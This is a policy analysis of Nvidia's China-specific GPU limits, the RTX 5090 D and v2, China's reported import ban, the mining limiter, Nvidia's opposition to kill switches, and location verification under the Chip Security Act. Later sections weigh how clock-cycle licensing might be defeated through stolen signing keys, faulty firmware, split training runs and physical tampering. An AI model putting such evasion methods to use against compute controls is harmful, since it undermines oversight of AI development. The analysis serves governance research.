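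It isn't known for certain how Nvidia reduced the AI speed. Before the launch, HWCooling relayed a leaked claim from Chiphell, a Chinese hardware forum, that Nvidia hadn't disabled any of the units that do AI arithmetic. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia would lock some features through firmware, but it also relied on a leak from Chiphell, so the two reports may not be independent. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W* reports that Tony Yu, the general manager of Asus China, later photographed the chip inside a 5090 D. It was a GB202, the same design as in the ordinary card.

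That supports the claim about the hardware, but a photograph of the chip's layout wouldn't show what its firmware does. Nvidia may also have used both methods. A fuse could permanently mark the chip as a D model, and signed firmware could read the fuse and make the AI units accept work less often.

### The three-second lock

The best-known description of the 5090 D's limits is a January 2025 post on the Chiphell forum by a user called Omonob, made before the card went on sale. It claimed that the card locked itself after three seconds if it detected AI work, cryptocurrency mining or the use of several cards together. The lock supposedly cut the card's power and speed. The post also claimed that owners couldn't overclock the card or change its power limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* relied on a machine translation of the post and distinguished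 these claims from the lower AI figure on Nvidia's own product page. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GeForce RTX 5090D for China has restricted AI, crypto-mining performance*, the poster wasn't sure whether the ordinary RTX 5090 behaved the same way.

A lock of this kind would detect workloads, as the mining limiter did. It would be an odd way to satisfy the export rule, because the score depends on the fastest speed a chip can reach. A card that ran at full speed for three seconds before slowing down would still score 6,704.

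Tests by people who bought the card contradict some of the claims. In February 2025, forum user sq89688 raised the clock of a Gigabyte 5090 D by 328 MHz and its power limit to 104%, or 600 watts, which improved its result in a graphics test by about 7% (*丐版5090d小超测试,比较满意*, 2025). So at least one retail card had neither an overclocking lock nor a fixed power limit. Professional overclockers raised the clock much further. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia's nerfed China-edition RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.6GHz*, Yu reached 3.4 GHz with liquid nitrogen and a modified board, and another team reached 3.65 GHz with a special BIOS from Nvidia.

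None of these tests measured AI speed, so they don't show whether overclocking raises it. Gigabyte set its card's clock to 2,467 MHz at the factory, above the 2,407 MHz in Nvidia's specification. If AI speed rises in proportion to the clock, the card's real score would be about 4,870, over the threshold before the owner changes anything. Either the cap limits AI speed regardless of the clock, or Nvidia's compliance depends on the official specification rather than on what each card can do.

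The claim about AI work is harder to settle. *5090D用ollama跑deepseek r1 32b的效果* (lh4357, 2025) describes another owner's run of a language model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on a 5090 D. The run lasted about 84 seconds, so the card didn't stop such work after three seconds. But other people in the discussion noticed that the card was hardly faster than an RTX 4090, and the owner of an ordinary RTX 5090 wondered whether Nvidia had limited the 5090 D's power.

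The 29% cut probably isn't the reason. To produce each token (a word or part of one) for a single user, the card has to read almost the whole model from memory. The model took up 19 GB and the card's memory can deliver about 1,790 GB/s, so it could produce at most

1,790 ÷ 19 ≈ 94 tokens a second.

Each parameter needs roughly two operations per token, so even at that speed the card would perform only about 6 trillion operations a second. The capped card can still do about 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 50 times as many. Software that wasn't yet ready for a card in its first weeks on sale or a hidden power limit could explain the disappointing speed, and the test can't distinguish between them.

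A general test of computing speed shows no sign of a broad slowdown. FPSBench's *GPU Comparison* lists a score of 28,396 for the 5090 D and 26,756 for the ordinary 5090. The 5090 D's small lead probably reflects differences between the computers people used, and the test doesn't measure the AI units that Nvidia slowed.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of two 5090 Ds working together. By April 2025 Chinese firms were fitting the cards with coolers suited to AI workstations, according to TechPowerUp's *Chinese Firms Equip GeForce RTX 5090D with Blower-Type Coolers for AI Workstations* (2025). These coolers blow hot air out of the back of the case, which is mainly useful when several cards sit side by side. Their use suggests that the cards can work together, but it isn't conclusive, because a workstation can also hold just one card.

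The poster may have run into a restriction that isn't specific to China. The owner of a machine with eight ordinary RTX 5090s wrote on the Chinese developer site CSDN that Nvidia's driver doesn't let GeForce cards send data directly to one another. The cards can still share a job, but the data has to pass through the computer's main memory, which is slower.

### Avoiding the cap by buying another card

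There is no good public evidence that anyone has restored the 5090 D's full AI speed. It was easier for buyers to obtain ordinary RTX 5090s, despite the export controls. TechRadar described a Chinese factory where robotic arms removed the chips and memory from gaming cards and other machines mounted them on narrower boards for servers. According to Wccftech, companies wanted these cards because they had full AI performance, unlike the 5090 D.

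GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) documents the trade in banned GPUs through interviews with middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers, and with repair shops that salvage parts. Someone who could buy an uncapped card had little reason to spend months attacking the firmware of a capped one, so the lack of a known hack doesn't show that the cap is secure.

### The RTX 5090 D v2

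The first 5090 D was on sale for only a few months. In spring 2025 the US government tightened its rules again, and Nvidia's partners were reportedly told to stop selling the card in China (Zuhair, *NVIDIA Reportedly Prepares For a Ban On The GeForce RTX 5090D*; TweakTown, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China*). In August Nvidia introduced a replacement, the RTX 5090 D v2, which has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB and a narrower memory bus, the set of connections between the chip and its memory.

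The new cuts affect the kind of AI work that the first cap barely affected. If Nvidia narrowed the bus in proportion to the memory and kept the same memory speed, the v2 can read about 1,340 GB/s, which lowers the ceiling in the example above from 94 tokens a second to 71. The difference was smaller in practice. The Chinese site Expreview found the v2 about 2% slower than the first version in games and about 10% slower in AI tests, according to Wccftech. The v2 was up to 19% slower in Blender, a 3D design program.

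Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2* mentions reports that AI companies were reversing the memory cut by refitting the cards with 48 GB, more than the ordinary RTX 5090 has. More memory lets a card hold a larger model, but it wouldn't widen the bus or lift the cap on arithmetic. Memory chips are separate parts soldered to the board, so a physical limit on memory can be easier for a workshop to undo than a signed firmware setting.

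| Product | What Nvidia reduced | Where the limit sits |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Speed of links between chips | Unknown |
| RTX 4090 D | Number of working cores | Silicon, probably disabled with fuses |
| RTX 5090 D | AI arithmetic | Reportedly firmware, not confirmed; a fuse may be involved |
| RTX 5090 D v2 | AI arithmetic, amount of memory, width of memory bus | Arithmetic reportedly firmware; amount of memory set by the chips on the board; bus unknown |

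The entry for the v2's arithmetic is based on *Second best not good enough, says China* (Peddie, 2026). Peddie wrote, without giving evidence, that Nvidia had locked the arithmetic in firmware.

### China's customs ban

In May 2026 the Chinese government reportedly blocked the v2 as well. The Financial Times reported on 19 May that China had added the card to a customs list of banned goods four days earlier, according to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026). The newspaper relied on a document and two people familiar with the matter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. Chinese manufacturers separately told the Hong Kong site HKEPC that customs had notified them.

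In early June the card maker Colorful disputed the ban, saying that the government had made no such decision and that Colorful was still making and selling the v2 (Mujtaba (2026), in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). Colorful had an interest in reassuring customers, and it could have been using chips already in the country. The Financial Times had better evidence, but China hadn't published a formal notice when The Next Web published *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*. Global Trade Alert's *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026) lists the measure as in force but describes it as reported.

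China's reason is also unclear. Peddie thought the ban made no sense because the smaller memory and narrower bus had already made the card unsuitable for serious AI work. But The Next Web reported that Chinese AI buyers were using it for training and inference (running a finished model) because they couldn't get more advanced chips. The small difference Expreview measured in AI tests is more consistent with The Next Web's report, at least for models that fit in 24 GB. If that report is right, the ban fits China's effort to move its AI companies to domestic chips from Huawei and Cambricon.

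### One speed for every buyer

A fixed cap avoids two problems that Nvidia had with its commercial limits. It doesn't have to recognise AI work, so nobody can get around it by disguising a program, as miners did with the Lite Hash Rate limiter. It also doesn't need a licence server or a key that expires, and it still applies if someone smuggles the card to another country. A government can check the cap by buying a card in a shop and measuring how fast it runs.

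A cap this simple can't be varied by user. A university laboratory in China loses the same 29% as a military one, and the US government can't restore the speed for a buyer it trusts, which an operating licence would let it do. The government also can't easily change the cap on cards already sold. Each time the rules tightened, Nvidia designed a new product, and the old ones stayed in use.

A cap on each card also doesn't limit how many cards someone buys. By the official figures, 17 capped 5090 Ds can do slightly more AI arithmetic than 12 ordinary RTX 5090s. If a job divides neatly among the cards, the cap makes computing power more expensive, but buyers can still get it.

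## Nvidia's motives and its opposition to mandated chip controls

The US government set the speed limit on Nvidia's gaming cards for China, and Nvidia complied because it couldn't otherwise sell them there. A rule that made chips report their location, or stop working without a licence, would go further, and Nvidia has argued against such rules since 2025. The mining limiter, which Nvidia chose to add, probably does little to undermine that opposition. It made the cards less useful to some of Nvidia's keenest customers, but it cost Nvidia very little and may even have made it money.

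### What Nvidia gained from the mining limiter

In early 2021 Nvidia could sell every GeForce card it made. If the limiter put off a miner, a gamer would buy the card instead, so Nvidia lost few sales. The limiter also let Nvidia show gamers that it was on their side. That goodwill is hard to measure, but gamers, unlike miners, were likely to keep buying cards after the mining boom.

When an earlier mining boom ended with the fall in cryptocurrency prices in 2018, miners stopped buying cards and sold their old ones, while shops still had plenty of new stock. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 45% from a year earlier, to $954 million in the quarter to January 2019. Nvidia's mining-only cards had no display outputs, so miners couldn't later sell them to gamers in place of new GeForce cards.

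The limiter made these cards, which Nvidia called Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMP), easier to sell. Nvidia rated the slowest model, the CMP 30HX, at 26 MH/s on Ethereum. An unrestricted RTX 3060 was much faster, so few miners would have chosen a 30HX at a similar price. With the limiter, the two cards mined at about the same speed.

Nvidia's quarterly results for fiscal 2022 give its CMP revenue, shown here beside its gaming revenue:

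| Quarter ending | CMP revenue | Gaming revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2021 | $155 million | $2.76 billion |
| 1 August 2021 | $266 million | $3.06 billion |
| 31 October 2021 | $105 million | $3.22 billion |
| 30 January 2022 | $24 million | $3.42 billion |

CMP sales totaled $550 million, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the year. Nvidia had forecast $400 million for the second quarter, but sales fell a third short. That quarter ended two weeks before NBMiner released its first partial bypass, so the bypass can't explain the shortfall. It may have contributed to the later decline, since miners who could speed up a GeForce card had less reason to buy a CMP. But China was also shutting down its mining farms in mid-2021, and the effects of the bypass and the shutdowns are hard to separate.

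CMP sales were therefore probably a bonus for Nvidia rather than its main reason for the limiter. The separate line also let Nvidia tell investors how much it was earning from miners, which it had failed to do during the previous boom. In May 2022 it paid $5.5 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC found that mining had contributed significantly to the growth of Nvidia's gaming revenue in two quarters of fiscal 2018, and that Nvidia had information showing this but omitted it from its quarterly reports. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings.

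The SEC case concerned Nvidia's disclosures to investors, not a limit on a GPU, but it is relevant to governance because it shows that Nvidia can omit important information it has about its customers from its public statements.

### The August 2025 statement

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's case against built-in controls in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A week earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a data-centre chip with reduced performance that Nvidia made for China. The regulators claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely.

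Nvidia published its answer in both English and Chinese, and it had two governments to persuade. Members of the US Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, confirmed that officials were discussing changes to chips or their software for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025).

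Reber's main argument was that kill switches and backdoors would make chips less secure. A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way around its normal access checks. Either would create a single point of failure, he argued, because anyone who stole the means of control or found a flaw in it could attack every chip that had it. Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, so the damage could extend far beyond AI companies. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

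He also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a plan to keep copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and its backdoor made people trust it less. But the best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users encrypt their messages without giving the government access, and didn't let strangers read them. Clipper is therefore better evidence that users can evade a mandated control than that the control endangers them.

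Reber's argument is strong against a master key that can switch off chips on command. Someone who stole such a key could do far more harm than the criminals who got hold of Nvidia's expired Windows certificates in 2022. An operating licence doesn't need such a command, because the chip slows or stops when nobody renews its permission. An attacker could still stop many chips by blocking renewals, and even a badly configured firewall can leave a paying vGPU customer without a licence.

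The argument hardly applies to a location check, which can't stop a chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the method its experts describe needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. It suggests that Nvidia treated tracking and backdoors as the same problem because both could make foreign customers distrust its chips.

### Nvidia's own limits as a counterargument

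Nvidia designed GeForce cards to detect one kind of work and slow it down, and its vGPU software stops running CUDA programs if a machine goes too long without a licence. Selling these products makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that controls on use have no place in a trustworthy system.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* makes a similar argument about data. The fund, which supports the Act, notes that Nvidia promotes tools that record each GPU's power use and temperature. Power readings could reveal when a company is training a model, so the fund considers it less intrusive to check that a chip is within about 50 miles of a given place.

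Nvidia could reply that its commercial limits were different. It told buyers about them, applied them to newly sold cards, slowed cards rather than disabling them, and gave no government a key. Some of these distinctions are stronger than others.

Nvidia announced the mining limiter before the RTX 3060 went on sale, and it documents the penalties for running vGPU software without a licence. But it never published the signs of mining that the limiter looked for, and it didn't announce the limiter's removal. Disclosure distinguishes Nvidia's limits from a secret backdoor, but not from most proposals for on-chip governance, since a law passed by Congress is public too.

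The claim about new cards is true of the mining limiter but not of the 2017 data-centre clause. Companies such as Sakura had already bought their GeForce cards when Nvidia changed the terms for new driver downloads. The Chip Security Act would mostly affect future exports, although it would also cover older chips if they were re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The Act isn't obviously harsher on existing owners than Nvidia's 2017 change was.

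The mining limiter only slowed cards, but for an AI company, losing CUDA on an unlicensed vGPU machine is almost like having no GPU. Nvidia could cause this remotely for customers who get their licences from its cloud. The card still works without vGPU software, so Nvidia can fairly claim that its chips have no kill switch, but its licensing system can have a similar effect on customers who depend on it.

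The last distinction is the best supported. There is no sign in any of these cases that Nvidia gave a government a key or let officials decide who could use a particular card. But CNAS's proposal would let the manufacturer issue operating licences itself, and a location check doesn't require a government key either. Foreign customers may not find the distinction very reassuring, since Nvidia holds the firmware keys and must obey American law.

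Nvidia has a better reply, which is that the stakes are higher for data-centre chips. If the mining limiter failed, a miner earned more than Nvidia intended, and if it slowed the wrong program, someone's home computer ran badly. A faulty or stolen control over data-centre chips could shut down a cloud company, and a hostile government would put much more effort into attacking it than miners put into avoiding the limiter. Nvidia could consistently accept a limit that some users bypass on a $329 card and reject the same design for a hospital's servers. But this argument supports demanding a very secure control, whereas Nvidia rejected hardware controls altogether.

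Reber did not object to optional software features under the user's control, such as a phone owner's ability to find a lost phone. The mining limiter would fail his test because it was neither optional nor under the user's control.

### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

The leading proposal for locating chips relies on the time a message takes to travel. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with its own key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives within that time, the chip can be at most 150 km away, because the signal had to go there and back.

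Suppose a company claims to have a chip in Kuala Lumpur but has sent it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. Light travels about 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a server in Kuala Lumpur would have to wait at least 5,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 17 thousandths of a second for the chip's reply. The smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the chip can't appear to be close to the server unless someone extracts its key and uses it to reply from Kuala Lumpur.

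Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. Five hundred servers would cost $12.5 million a year, which Nvidia earns from data centres in about 35 minutes at its fiscal 2026 rate. The direct cost therefore can't explain its resistance.

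### What Nvidia has said about locating its chips

Nvidia seems to have given different people different answers about whether chips can be located. In 2025 it told congressional staff that they couldn't be, according to former staffers whose accounts appeared in Semafor and then in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). It reportedly said that tracking would require entirely new technology and would be easy to fool. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

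By December 2025 Nvidia had built a location verification feature for its chips and shown it privately, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The feature used the chips' confidential computing functions and could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers could choose whether to install it. Yet in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

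Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, gave another account in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't confirm his account, and the reports don't date the conversations.

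| Date | Source of the claim | Could Nvidia locate its chips? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Former congressional staff, describing what Nvidia told them | No, and tracking would be easy to fool |
| December 2025 | Unnamed sources, describing a private demonstration | Yes, to the level of a country |
| March 2026 | Semiconductor Industry Association | Possibly not |
| November 2026 | Foster, describing private talks with Nvidia | Yes |

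Some of the conflict may come from people answering different questions. Nvidia can build software that reports an honest customer's location, but that doesn't prove it can stop a determined smuggler from faking a location. The trade association also represents other companies, some of which may have chips less suited to tracking. Even so, Nvidia had a working feature three months before the association questioned whether tracking was feasible, and there is no sign that Nvidia publicly corrected the impression that it might not be.

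### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. By July, people involved expected it to be included in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The House had passed a version without comparable limits on chip exports (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026), so the Act's chances depended on the final negotiations.

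On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker needed to approve the Act's inclusion in the annual defence package, according to people who spoke to the journalist Maggie Eastland. Before the Act could become law, Congress still had to publish the final package and vote on it, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

News reports differ on whether the Act would require companies to track the location of chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes it as requiring chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors. Eastland's description of a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring is closer to the published versions of the bill.

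One detailed version is the amendment that Bill Huizenga, the Act's main sponsor in the House, offered in June (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism could be any of the following, or something else that Commerce found convincing:

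- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it still controls all the chips
- location checks that time a signal to a landmark server, using secure software or firmware

Commerce could therefore require location checks, but it could also accept inspections, which may be much easier to cheat. Rehman (2026) points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced, so a company that knew the date could move incriminating items before the inspectors arrived.

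Huizenga's version gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, while the 2025 bill allowed 180 days. Commerce could also waive the requirement in some circumstances if it placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. The final wording may differ, but Eastland's sources expected minimal changes to the bills.

The Act wouldn't cover GeForce cards, because it applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia justified its 2017 licence ban by saying that GeForce cards weren't designed for data centres, and the same claim would keep an RTX 5090 outside the Act, even if a Chinese workshop later rebuilt the card for a server.

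Supporters overstate the Act's protection against kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the Act explicitly forbids them. Huizenga's version only bars reading the section as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a block on use outside a permitted area). Commerce couldn't cite the Act as an order to require one, but the Act doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring one under some other legal power. Another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement authority. A clause similar to the one on kill switches covers location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware.

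### Making the tracking tool compulsory

Nvidia began to change its position before Congress could vote. Its location feature became part of Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their GPUs. At launch in December 2025, the software was optional and couldn't disable a chip. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that it was a poor tool against smuggling because a smuggler could decline to install it. In May 2026, Nvidia (2026) was still promoting it as a way to monitor and optimise large numbers of GPUs.

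In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told computing companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. That status brings a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia had a similar advantage over Sakura in 2017.

On 30 November Nvidia went further, announcing that it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence so that it could verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, as reported in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Reber described acceptable software as optional, and Fleet Intelligence no longer is, at least for those customers.

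The timing suggests political pressure was the main reason. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress that week. He had resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia had earlier made only modest efforts to control exports. About three dozen of its 42,000 employees worked on its global trade compliance team, according to a New York Times investigation that The Business Times republished as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The New York Times also estimated that Nvidia had spent more on lobbying in Washington since 2022 than on expanding that team. Nvidia told the newspaper that Megaspeed was on a block list by summer 2025, but shipping records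 showed that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed over the next eight months.

Nvidia still had reason to worry about sales. Industry executives argued that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Freedom Bunker, citing Semafor, reports that Nvidia's top lawyer fought a plan to make the company identify the cloud customers who would use its H200 chips in China, calling it a deal-killer.

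But tracking could also protect sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a government that can't trace chips will restrict exports to whole regions instead. On 17 November the Commerce Department announced restrictions on shipments to Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Standard. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could materially affect its business. If proof of location persuades the government to let more chips through, Nvidia has a commercial reason to provide it. Huizenga's amendment offers a similar incentive by asking Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

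The new requirement may prove weak. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties customers face, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs when Nvidia made the announcement. By comparison, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

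Nvidia has now accepted compulsory tracking for some customers, but nothing it announced would let anyone stop a chip remotely. The Chip Security Act wouldn't require that either. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Reber's objections apply much more directly to that bill, and Nvidia hasn't publicly withdrawn them.

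## Whether such limits would hold against governments and AI developers

Foster's bill would depend on chips that do not work without a current licence. The mining limiter and the vGPU licence are Nvidia's closest commercial precedents, and people bypassed both. Most were miners and hobbyists, though, and a government or a large AI developer could spend far more on an attack. But an operating licence could be simpler and better protected than the mining limiter.

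### A licence measured in clock cycles

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how offline licensing might work on existing chips after a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file containing an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), the identity of the one chip that may use it, and a licence number. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

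The chip would go through these steps:

1. After the usual firmware checks at start-up, the chip looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has already used, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. It records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It runs normally while the meter counts down.
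5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. It does no more computing until it finds one.

The owner could email the regulator a list of chip identities and load the licences by hand, so the system would work in a data centre with no internet connection.

The chip must keep a record of used licences that the owner cannot erase, or one licence could be reused forever. Petrie suggests storing the record in spare fuses, which nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence uses up one bit, 100 bits allow one licence every 18 days over five years, and 30 bits allow one every two months. Restarts would use up bits too, because the chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. Each licence would therefore have to last a long time, so an owner who lost the regulator's approval could keep computing for weeks. Alternatively,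 the chip could generate a random request at each start-up and wait for the regulator to sign it. This needs no record of old licences, but the owner would depend on a prompt reply after every restart.

Petrie guessed in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, but warned that this was hard to estimate without the chips' private design details. According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), enforcement mechanisms were still largely policy proposals rather than buildable designs.

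### Simpler than the mining limiter

Petrie thought his changes would probably be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 mining restrictions, because the chip has "no need to distinguish between workload types". This does remove the part of the limiter that miners attacked most successfully. With a clock meter, slowing a program down, as NBMiner did, would only get less work out of the same number of cycles, and mining a second coin at the same time, as T-Rex did, would use up the same allowance.

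An owner might still make a licence last longer by slowing the processor. Some AI work, such as generating text for a single user, depends mainly on memory speed. If the meter counted only the main processor's clock cycles, an owner doing such work could slow that clock by 30%, leave the memory at full speed, and make the licence last about 43% longer with little loss of output. A regulator could allow for this by issuing smaller licences or by metering time instead of cycles.

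Because the meter is so simple, it can't exempt harmless work. A chip without a licence stops whether it is training a dangerous model or analysing medical scans. A regulator that wanted to restrict only large training runs would need to know what the chip was doing, and so would face the limiter's main problem again.

The licensing system in the RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues (2024) could restrict one capability of an unlicensed chip and leave the rest working. O'Gara and colleagues explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the system consists of licences, meters and throttling actions. The meter could count arithmetic operations, energy, or data sent to memory or to other chips. Heavy traffic between chips, for example, suggests that many of them are working on one model. Restricting only the metered capability is more precise than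 stopping the whole chip, but it would probably need some of the same tuning as the mining limiter.

On-chip governance could also fail in ways similar to Nvidia's limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) warns that a developer could split a large training run into many small ones that each stay under a cap. The mining software NBMiner similarly kept each card under its threshold. The paper also cites DeepMind research in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips and performed comparably. That would weaken any limit on links between chips, including the kind Nvidia built into the A800 and H800.

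### The failures that remain

The table compares Petrie's basic design with the ways people got around Nvidia's limits. The answers are inferences from the design, since nobody has publicly tested it.

| What went wrong for Nvidia | Would clock-cycle licensing prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Miners stayed below the limiter's threshold | Yes, there is no threshold |
| Miners ran a second coin, or switched coins | Yes, all work uses the same allowance |
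| A cheap plug made a mining computer look like a gaming PC | Yes, the rest of the computer is irrelevant |
| Imitation servers handed out vGPU licences | Yes, unless someone steals a signing key |
| Nvidia signed a driver without the full limit | No |
| Intruders stole internal files and certificates | No |

Driver 470.05 is the most troubling precedent. Smith concluded from it that such systems "are only as strong as their weakest link", which in that case was Nvidia's driver team. If a chipmaker accidentally signed firmware that skipped the licence check, rollback protection wouldn't help until the owner installed a corrected version. The regulator couldn't force the owner to install it by withholding licences, because a chip running the faulty firmware wouldn't need any.

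CNAS proposed a separate security module that would stop a chip from running unless its firmware was up to date. This might solve the problem if the module didn't depend on the firmware it was checking. Each new licence could specify the lowest firmware version the module should accept, so that a fix could be required even on an offline chip.

A thief could defeat Petrie's system with either of two private keys. The first is the regulator's, which signs licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three, so that stealing one key isn't enough. But the second key, the chipmaker's, signs the firmware that contains the regulators' public keys. Someone who had it could replace those public keys with their own and then issue unlimited licences, so it needs at least as much protection as the regulators' keys. LAPSUS$ doesn't seem to have obtained Nvidia's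 firmware keys, but an intelligence service could try for much longer.

We can learn very little about physical attacks from Nvidia's record, because miners never needed them. Someone with physical access to a chip might interfere with the signals that its meter uses to measure how much work the chip has done. According to Petrie, Kulp and colleagues recommended comparing several readings. Petrie adds that the owner should lose the rest of the licence if the readings don't match. He expects many physical attacks would need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate offline licensing as easy to introduce through firmware but low in resistance to tampering.

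### Hardening against the owner

The protection a chip needs depends on who has it. CNAS distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues also use. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and don't care whether they are caught.

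A business that doesn't buy all the vGPU licences it needs belongs in the first setting. An AI company that secretly uses more computing power than it is allowed belongs in the second, as does a smuggler. A government that has seized a shipment of chips belongs in the third. Ethereum miners don't fit any of the three well, since they had small budgets but little reason to hide. Nvidia's experience with them is a poor test of whether such limits would hold against a secret, well-funded attack or an open attack by a state.

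Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders. With an operating licence, the owner may be the attacker and can take as long as they like. O'Gara and colleagues warn that some of the necessary tools are becoming cheaper, including electron microscopes that can image a chip and ion beams that can alter one. They distinguish several kinds of protection:

- Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly that someone has interfered with it.
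- Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers but not all.
- Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by erasing a key.
- Tamper-proof hardware is beyond the means of every relevant attacker.

Much of the research on these protections concerns smart cards and other low-power chips. An AI chip uses hundreds of watts, so an enclosure that keeps people out must also let heat escape. The enclosure also makes repairs harder.

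False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a protective enclosure wrongly detects an attack once in 100 years of use. A data centre with 100,000 of them would have 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. If each alarm erased a key that the GPU needs to start, the operator would keep losing working GPUs. Nvidia's customers accept some failures in vGPU licensing, but those failures don't usually destroy the hardware.

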